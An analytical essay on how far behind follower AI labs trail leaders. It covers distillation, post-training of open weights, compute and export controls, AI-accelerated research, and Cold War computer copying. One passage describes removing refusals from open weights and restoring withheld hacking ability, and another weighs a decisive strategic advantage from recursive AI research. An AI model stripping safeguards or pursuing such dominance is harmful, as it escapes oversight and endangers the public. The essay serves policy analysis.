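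EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index. The gap had roughly quadrupled in six weeks because the leaders had released new models. A model trained by copying another can surpass it, but to get ahead of the frontier it would also have to surpass that model's successor, with no better model left to copy.

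### Improving a model already in hand

A restricted actor that holds a model's weights can keep improving the model after its release. K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and Moonshot AI did not repeat the *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company instead spent much more compute on the later *post-training* stage, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. The work took at most 99 days, the time between the two releases.

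| Measure | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | about 44 | 55 | Artificial Analysis |
| Long coding jobs | 56% | 61% | Moonshot |
| False claims in a stress test (lower is better) | 23.4% | 8.3% | Moonshot |
| Exploiting real software flaws | 33.3% | 81% | Moonshot |

The index scores come from Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms the score of 55. The figures for false claims and software flaws come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A developer's own tests tend to favor its latest model, but the index, which an outside firm runs, also shows a large gain. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the open-weight lag on Raschka's index fell by 130 days, entirely because of further training on a model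 that was already public.

Moonshot made Kimi K2.7 Code from K2.6. According to Moonshot's figures, listed by LabIndex, the new model scored 62.0 on the company's own coding benchmark, up from 50.9 for K2.6, and used about 30% fewer tokens for reasoning.

Further training can close the distance only so far. Moonshot's technical report on K3 observes that open-model developers had improved their post-training quickly while leaving their base models at around a trillion parameters. As *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the argument, better post-training on bases of similar size makes open models more like one another while the best closed models pull further ahead. That was Moonshot's case for building a model as large as K3, and Huxiu reports that the company plans to make its next flagship larger still. Further training of a model this big also needs a great deal of hardware.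 States, large companies and developers like Moonshot can do it, but a criminal group would have to start from a much smaller model.

An agent's performance also depends on the program around the model, often called a *harness*, which gives it tools, returns the results of its actions and decides when it should stop. Scores depend on this program enough that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the notes that accompany the weights, specifies which harness the company used for its coding results and gives a separate score of 67.3 for K3 under a simpler public one. The prompt and the token budget also affect scores, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2 and Lyptus with GPT-5.3 Codex.

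Followers already use larger token budgets. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so part of its score comes from using more tokens. The Decoder reported that Moonshot released tools for running agents at scale along with K3's weights. A better harness is ordinary software that is easy to copy, and somebody with a year-old model can install it the day it comes out. The leader's customers can install it too, so the gap between the old model and the leader's stays about the same. But if a task has a fixed threshold, the old model may now meet it when it could not before.

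Anyone who has a model's weights can also change it in ways its developer tried to prevent. They can train away its refusals, and they may be able to restore skills the developer held back. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the company's tasks on exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The odds of success were about 19 times K3's for the version with the material and still more than eight times K3's for the released version. Most of the gain in hacking seems to have come with the general improvement in coding, which no developer wants to leave out.

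## What keeps the leader ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI can also keep improving their models after release, with far more computing power than their rivals have. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

### What less compute costs

A developer with less compute runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Some discoveries also help more at a larger scale. According to Ho, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. A laboratory with more compute therefore gained more from it than one with less, although both could read about it.

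This handicap affects the finished models less than one might expect. Epoch AI lists estimates of the compute used to make some models next to their scores on its index, the ECI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

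Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and less than a tenth of GPT-5's, and came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. xAI used about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly lower. Epoch labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and a two-point difference is well within the margin of error. Still, having a tenth of the training compute seems to set a follower back by months rather than years. The figures cover only training, though, and the companies' total spending matters more for experiments.

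Ho guesses that the overall difference in compute has not changed much over time, and that this is why the lag has not changed much either. Ho also sees reasons to expect the difference to widen soon. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, but in April Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

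Moonshot responded with a bigger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 doubts that the larger size has closed the gap, because Claude Mythos Preview reportedly has about ten trillion parameters and several American companies were working on models that large. If these partly rumoured numbers are right, Moonshot has matched the size of the previous generation of American models.

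### What it costs to run an old model

Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need to match the leader's spending. The UK AI Security Institute calculated the cost of its simulated attacks on a company network from the developers' advertised prices. An attempt that used 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Institute gave each model ten attempts, which would cost roughly $850, $460 and $12.

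DeepSeek's model was the weakest attacker of the four, so part of its low price reflects lower quality. The Institute therefore compared costs on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. The Institute ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed from these figures, but a criminal group could afford any of these models.

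A group that wants to hide its requests from every host needs its own hardware, which costs more. K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, more than forty times the memory of a top gaming card. A small gang would probably settle for a smaller model.

Compute also limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once. scaling01 points out that in a serious conflict it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's latest chips or only older, slower ones, even if both sides had equally good models. One break-in takes few chips, but searching all of a rival's software for flaws or using AI to do research could take many.

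### Models that stay private

Raschka's 93-day figure covers only released models, and the leaders' staff have better ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates one point lower, on 9 June. If the February version of Mythos Preview was as good as the one announced in April, which scaling01 says is uncertain, Anthropic's staff had a model of roughly this ability 15 weeks before the public did.

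If Anthropic's staff also had Claude Fable 5.1 six weeks before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was really 135 days behind in December. If they had it 15 weeks before, the gap was 198 days, or six and a half months. In mid-July, about six weeks before the release, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, so the six-week figure is at least plausible.

Followers hold models back too, but apparently for less time. scaling01 thinks that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the real lag. scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July because the law on releasing models with dangerous hacking or weapons abilities was uncertain. The models that found the weaknesses in cryptography were also unreleased.

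A restricted actor who only downloads models also depends on what the followers decide to publish. Ho reports that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta, which once argued for open models, turned towards closed ones and then said it would eventually publish versions of its next generation. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the best Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, the Chinese government might still have models a few months old, but a gang that relied on downloads would fall another day behind every day.

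### AI that speeds up AI research

Leaders also use their private models to build the next ones. The best evidence of how much this helps is METR's November assessment, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

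The estimated twofold speed-up depends on how one analyses the benchmarks, and other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

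A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger effect on the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on training methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
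2. Methods improve through researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the compute for experiments hasn't changed, the amount of work must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the new pace for several months might therefore take about ten times as much work.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. On that view, a four-month lead would give each researcher more than three years of time, although experiments would still run at their usual speed. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, used a different method, based on code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone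 had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

Cotra's second step is the weakest, because Anthropic had every reason to buy more compute for experiments once its researchers could do more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows for this and cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

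progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With this formula, tripling the speed of progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only three times as much if compute triples too. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments. Who is right matters a good deal to followers, because anyone can download a fairly good AI researcher, but a company with a tenth of the chips can't run as many experiments.

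Followers get some of the same help. According to scaling01, K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster on chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a second piece of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reports the *log-perplexity* of OpenAI's models, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

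According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these scores, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These seemingly small differences go along with very different abilities.

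Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A four-month lag meant a gap of 0.007 on the old line and means 0.052 on the new one, so a follower who stayed four months behind OpenAI would now have a gap about seven times as large.

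This is one company's record on its own code, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI used little test data. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. The measure also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models became far more useful.

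Followers kept up well during those years, when most of the leaders' progress came from post-training and reasoning. Distillation transfers such skills fairly easily. A better base model is probably harder to copy, since a follower has to pretrain its own. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's record plotted against training compute. The comparison matters for the lag because followers with fewer chips will struggle to repeat the improvement if it came from bigger training runs, while better methods may spread.

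### A year of compounding

A simple example shows how these forces combine. Suppose that a model can do tasks twice as long for every 12 points it gains on some scale, and that each developer's monthly gain is proportional to the score of the model it uses for research. The leader starts at 100 and gains 6% a month, so the length of task its models can do doubles every two months at first, and its monthly gain doubles in about a year. All three followers start three months behind, at 84.

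The first follower has as much compute as the leader, so it also gains 6% of its own score each month. The second has a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, this reduces its speed to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's, so it gains 2.1% a month. The third also has a tenth of the compute, but it picks up methods from the leader, which closes 30% of the remaining gap each month.

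| Month | Leader | Equal compute | A tenth of the compute | A tenth, with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1 | 106 | 89 | 86 | 91 |
| 2 | 112 | 94 | 88 | 97 |
| 3 | 119 | 100 | 89 | 104 |
| 6 | 142 | 119 | 95 | 125 |
| 9 | 169 | 142 | 101 | 149 |
| 12 | 201 | 169 | 108 | 178 |
| Gap at month 12 | | 32 points | 93 points | 23 points |
| Lag at month 12 | | 3 months | 10.7 months | 2.1 months |

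The follower with equal compute repeats the leader's path three months later, but the gap between them doubles from 16 points to 32. At the start, the leader can do tasks 2.5 times as long as the follower can, and a year later more than six times as long. The follower does worse here than in the earlier tables, where progress was steady and a fixed lag kept the ratio constant. The third follower's gap also grows, even though it shortens its lag by almost a month.

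The second follower's lag more than triples in a year. Chinese laboratories have had about a tenth of the leaders' compute for some time, yet their lag has stayed roughly steady, so something like the third follower's spillover must be helping them. The third follower would have to close about 20% of the remaining distance every month to hold its lag at exactly three months.

A follower can also do research with the leader's public model instead of its own. If that model is six weeks behind the leader's private one, a follower with equal compute would start at 92% of the leader's research speed instead of 84%. Resold Claude accounts may therefore help a Chinese laboratory more as research tools than as a source of answers to copy.

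The example assumes that the leader's speed keeps doubling every year, which may not happen. It also ignores that a follower probably finds ideas more easily than the leader because it is further back. Tadepalli's formula covers only methods, whereas the scores here stand for overall ability.

### Whether a short lead could become permanent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether a leading AI project could get one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead finishes it before the next project starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For anything in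 between, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

Bostrom also lists past races for atomic and hydrogen bombs, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads. The runner-up was often close behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union and sent a person into space 23 days after it did. Other countries took much longer, and China did not send anyone into space until 2003.

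In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied a similar argument to China. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only ones with the strongest models. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Anthropic would benefit from export controls, but METR's findings make the mechanism he described more credible than it was at the time.

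Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Measured lags of three to eight months are shorter than that, so followers would have begun the same acceleration before the leader reached superintelligence. This is Bostrom's uncertain middle case. But the leader would progress fastest in the last few months. In the example above, it gains 6 points in the first month and 11 in the last, so a three-month lag covers more progress at the end of the year than at the start.

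Limited compute may slow the leader down. If progress depends on experiments as much as Tadepalli believes, a leader cannot speed up indefinitely just by adding AI researchers. This is a good argument against a sudden leap, but it doesn't help followers much, because they have fewer chips and would hit the same limit sooner.

Ideas also leak, which helps followers, but companies can try to prevent it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI disclosed its pretraining record, and Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer people may need to know how a new method works, so fewer could take it to a rival.

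Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and Axios took its release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the British and American evaluators found K3 well behind in hacking. That is consistent with Amodei's estimate in May 2026, ten weeks before the release, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 is a better test of his estimate. It could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview, so his range was slightly too long.

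Five months is a short lead for an ability that Anthropic had tried to restrict. But GLM-5.3 was catching up with a model that Anthropic's staff already had in February, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research only by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Followers have not yet shown that they can catch up with models built at the new pace.

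## Computers and chips: what controls on hardware achieved

Measurements of the lag between AI models go back only to 2023. Governments have tried to keep rivals on older hardware since the start of the Cold War, so computers and chips give a much longer record of how such lags change over time.

### The Soviet copies of IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger model and keep its software. The Soviet Union and its allies copied the family and called their version the Unified System (ES in Russian) or Ryad, meaning "series". *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes it as effectively reverse-engineered from System/360. By the time production ended in the 1990s, factories had built more than 15,000 of the machines.

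The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) gives enough dates to compare the originals with the copies. The second generation, Ryad II, followed IBM's System/370.

| Western original | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| System/360, first built 1964–65 | First Ryad model in production, 1972 | 7–8 years |
| System/370, 1970–71 | Ryad II, shipping in late 1979 | 8–9 years |
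| Main memory made of chips, 1971 | Soviet Ryad II models, expected in late 1980 | 9 years |
| Units of a mid-sized mainframe sharing one channel, about 1972–73 | ES-1033, 1974–75 | 2 years |

Soviet designers could take up an idea within a couple of years, but mass-producing a machine took them much longer. Their lag in mass production grew slightly between the first and second generations of computers.

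The CIA put the bloc about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviets and their allies would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers new products and the second covers machines in use, which are always older. The agency had also underestimated Soviet progress before. An earlier CIA memorandum said the USSR might be able to produce a computer suited to economic data processing by 1975 if it could buy Western production equipment, and that this would still be a copy of a machine the United States had mastered in 1964. The first Ryad went into production in 1972, though it worked badly at first.

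It is also unclear how much of the seven years the Soviets spent copying. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the research institute RAND, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to copy about ten years earlier. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when six countries signed a cooperation agreement. The copy took eight years to reach production if the leak was right, but only about three if the official date is right, in which case the rest of the delay came before the decision. The truth is probably in between, since the Soviets announced the project in 1967 and one ministry was already adapting IBM's software by 1968.

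### Why copying was slow

According to the CIA, the copiers understood System/360's software, at least on the surface, within a year or two of its delivery to IBM's customers. Some Soviet organisations owned IBM computers legally and could join SHARE, the user group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. The CIA judged that technical information helped the Ryad developers more than taking apart IBM machines did.

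Even so, Western experts thought the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. IBM's microprograms, the lowest layer of instructions, which control the circuits directly, were practically useless on Soviet circuits that ran at different speeds, so the engineers had to write their own. Young programmers found the translation work tedious. Nobody could learn how to test and assemble a very large program by reading about it. The commands stayed in English, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

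Parts were a worse problem. The Soviets tried to reproduce a popular series of Texas Instruments chips and had to change the design to get comparable speed. The CIA thought the Soviet process for making such chips resembled the American one of five to seven years earlier. The ES-1050, a large computer, used circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four. Western journals had praised multilayer boards, and the Soviets may not have noticed that American engineers had since lost enthusiasm for them because so many came out faulty. The ES-1050's circuits also ran very hot, and some of the machines reportedly sat nearly or completely idle for long periods after installation.

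A late copy was sometimes faster than the original. The East German ES-1040 was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM counterpart, the 360/50, possibly because circuit technology had improved in the years between them. But this advantage meant little, because IBM's customers had already moved on to System/370.

### Whether copying fixed the lag

Copying didn't keep the lag constant, but it is harder to show that it made the lag longer. The CIA credited the approach with removing many of the risks of a new design and, in some cases, saving labour and time. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* is more favourable. Earlier Soviet computers had differed greatly from Western engineering practice and international standards, and the essay calls adopting System/360 an "essential stimulus".

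Ryad became a constraint once customers had programs and trained staff for it, because the next machine had to be compatible and IBM set the standard. The CIA expected the bloc to need about seven years to recover its investment, so Ryad would dominate Soviet general-purpose computing past the mid-1980s whatever the West did. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which outsiders could not simply read, and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would respond by spying on IBM.

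Copying IBM displaced original Soviet design in general-purpose computing, where Ryad made up essentially the whole effort. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, the strongest Soviet computer of the late 1960s, had argued against following IBM. Soviet engineers kept building original machines for scientific and military work, but most of the money and factories went to Ryad. We can only guess whether Lebedev's approach would have shortened the lag, since original designs would have needed chips from the same factories.

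Western export controls don't fully explain the seven years either. In the earlier memorandum, the CIA reported that American rules and those of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their controls, had so far kept production technology from the USSR. It also blamed an economic system that was slow to turn good science into products. These dates don't show how much each factor contributed, but controls seem to have restricted the means of making chips more than knowledge of how computers worked.

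### Speed limits that kept rising

The United States also limited exports of finished computers above a certain speed, which regulators measured in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The first two figures below are the official definition of a supercomputer, and the others are the limits above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
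|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 |
| September 1993 | 2,000 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the threshold seven times in less than nine years. Between 1993 and 2002 the threshold rose 95-fold, doubling about every 15 months. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already concluded that progress in computing had made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, and recommended indexing them in some way.

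It would be easy to conclude that regulators simply gave in to manufacturers. Industry did want higher limits, but there was a reasoned case for them, which Seymour Goodman, who had earlier studied Ryad, worked out with two colleagues at Stanford. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, asked when a control on powerful computers makes sense at all. Their study became much of the basis for the changes that President Clinton announced that October. Three conditions have to hold, and Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, restated them:

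1. Some uses that matter to national security need powerful computers, and people without them can solve the problem only in a severely degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to pursue those uses.
3. Powerful computers have features that make effective control possible.

The third condition sets a floor. Some computers are too small, too common or too easy to buy elsewhere for anyone to control, so a limit below their level burdens sellers and stops nobody. The first condition sets a ceiling, because a limit above what the important uses require protects nothing. If *U* is the power that buyers can get anyway and *R* is the power that a particular use requires, a control can affect that use only while

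R > U

*R* for a given use stays roughly constant, or falls when somebody writes better software. *U* grows every year. If *U* doubles every *d* months, the control has

d × log₂(R / U)

months left. Suppose that some weapons calculation needed 100,000 MTOPS when buyers could freely get 7,000. With a doubling time of 15 months, the control would last just under five years. The formula explains why regulators kept raising the limit and also why the raises did not mean that controls had failed. A use that needed a million MTOPS was still out of reach in 2002.

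In 1998 the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the 1995 decision. That decision rested on the view that trying to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become "increasingly ineffectual" and would harm the credibility of the controls. The auditors objected that the study behind the decision had too little evidence that such machines were available worldwide, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The objection is fair, since sellers benefit from the claim that buyers can get the machines anyway. But according to the US Commerce Department, the 1998 study found the technology "evolving at an astounding rate", and the auditors did not show that a lower limit would have held.

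Speed per machine was also becoming a poor measure because buyers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster. An exporter can refuse to sell one very fast machine, but it is much harder to refuse a thousand ordinary ones sold separately. By the time Fergusson (2006) briefed Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, high-performance computing included clusters as well as single supercomputers. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure that year.

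### The sliding scale and its return

American policy on chips followed the same pattern until 2022. On 16 September that year Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described it as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said that because so many other technologies depend on advanced chips, the country must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips.

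The 2022 rules set fixed performance limits instead of a sliding scale, so the gap would widen with each new generation of chips unless someone raised the limits. Sullivan in effect chose a growing capability gap over a fixed lag.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. After the government tightened the rules in 2023, the company made the H20 for China. It had about 15% of the raw speed of the H100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, so the H20 was much better at running models than at training them. As with MTOPS, the regulators had not measured a feature that made the chips useful to buyers.

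In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. Chinese regulators then questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The case-by-case review followed in January 2026, under a rule that also capped H200 sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers.

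That cap matters more than the H200's age. The H200 has about the same raw speed as the H100, and a rule issued in November 2026 treats 750 H100s as roughly equal to 330 of the next generation's B200s. By that measure, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If the generation after that, called Rubin, brought a similar gain, a chip two generations old would be about a fifth as fast as the newest. A company could make up the difference with five times as many chips, more electricity and a good deal of engineering. An age limit without a limit on numbers would therefore make computing power in China more expensive without capping the amount.

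Trump's approval of the H200 was hardly tested. Beijing had not officially cleared imports, Egypt Independent reported, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had conditional approval to buy a certain number. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge said Beijing had to weigh its immediate need for advanced chips against its push for self-reliance. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips. In November, Washington was said to be considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory chips, according to a caption in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

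People who favour selling American chips to China argue that Chinese companies that can buy them have less reason to build up Chinese suppliers. The experts quoted in that article agree about the incentive, and expect tighter restrictions to hurt Chinese developers in the short term while encouraging Beijing to speed up its own chip development. The Ryad record gives some reason to doubt that the incentive is decisive, because the Soviet bloc had strong reasons to build better chips and still fell further behind.

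### Years behind and total computing power

Chinese chipmaking has trailed Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, by a fairly steady number of years. TSMC began mass production at what the industry calls 7 nanometres in 2018, and a comparable chip from China's SMIC appeared in a Huawei phone five years later, in 2023. TSMC moved to 5 nanometres in 2020. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found an improved SMIC process in another Huawei phone but judged it still clearly less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which puts the lag at that step at more than five years.

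Much of China's shortage of computing power comes from its lack of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, traces the shortage to American, Japanese and Dutch limits on such equipment. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines that need more passes over each chip, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

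How far behind this leaves China in AI depends on whether one compares single chips or systems of many chips. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that its chips were one generation behind American ones but that linking many of them together made up for the gap. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 partly supports his claim. It connects 384 processors and, by the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate, has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system. It also uses nearly four times as much electricity, but China can tolerate that because it builds power stations quickly.

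But the 384 processors are hard to produce in volume. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip policy, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Triolo makes the same point about Chinese suppliers in general: "Their problem is they can't get the volume."

The two measures give very different pictures:

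| Measure | Leader / follower |
|---|---|
| One chip, one generation behind | about 2.3 |
| Total output, Huawei at 5% of Nvidia | 20 |
| Total output, Huawei at 2% of Nvidia | 50 |

If Ren is right about the single chip and McGuire is right about the total, Nvidia is selling nearly nine times as many chips as Huawei makes, after allowing for the difference in speed. If the leader's output doubles every year, a 20-fold ratio in total output corresponds to a lag of 4.3 years, and a 50-fold ratio to 5.6. A Chinese chip could therefore be one generation behind while China's total output falls further behind every year.

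McGuire favours strict controls and Ren sells the chips in question, so neither is impartial. But their claims are compatible, and total computing power probably matters more for AI, because training runs, experiments and serving customers all draw on it.

The gap in computing power between AI developers is smaller than the 20-fold difference in chip output, though, because Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits American limits on computing power with helping to produce a seven-month lead. It says DeepSeek's low prices were irrelevant for the time being because the company lacked the computing power to serve many customers. It also accuses DeepSeek of saving hundreds of millions of dollars or more through distillation.

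So China is several years behind in chip supply but some months behind in models. Hardware controls have evidently limited how many people can use a Chinese model at once more than they have limited the model's quality. BOFIT, which is less concerned with defending the controls, describes Chinese developers as catching up and responding to scarcity with innovations. The seven-month lead is real, but the article does not establish how long it would have been without the controls, and the many other possible explanations make that hard to estimate.

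### Rented chips and the nine-month estimate

Until November 2026, Chinese laboratories legally got around the limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Such chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to The Information, as cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on people familiar with the companies, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year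 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and training might use 40% of that. A cluster at the threshold, with 750 H100s, would take about seven and a half months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5, and more than two years to do GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. A developer could spread its work over several small data centres, but a single training run is hard to split that way. By Goodman's test, the threshold is therefore a sensible limit on training.

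The rule does almost nothing to limit the use of AI models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so 750 accelerators could run eleven copies at once. The rule would not help a government worried about what a single copy can do.

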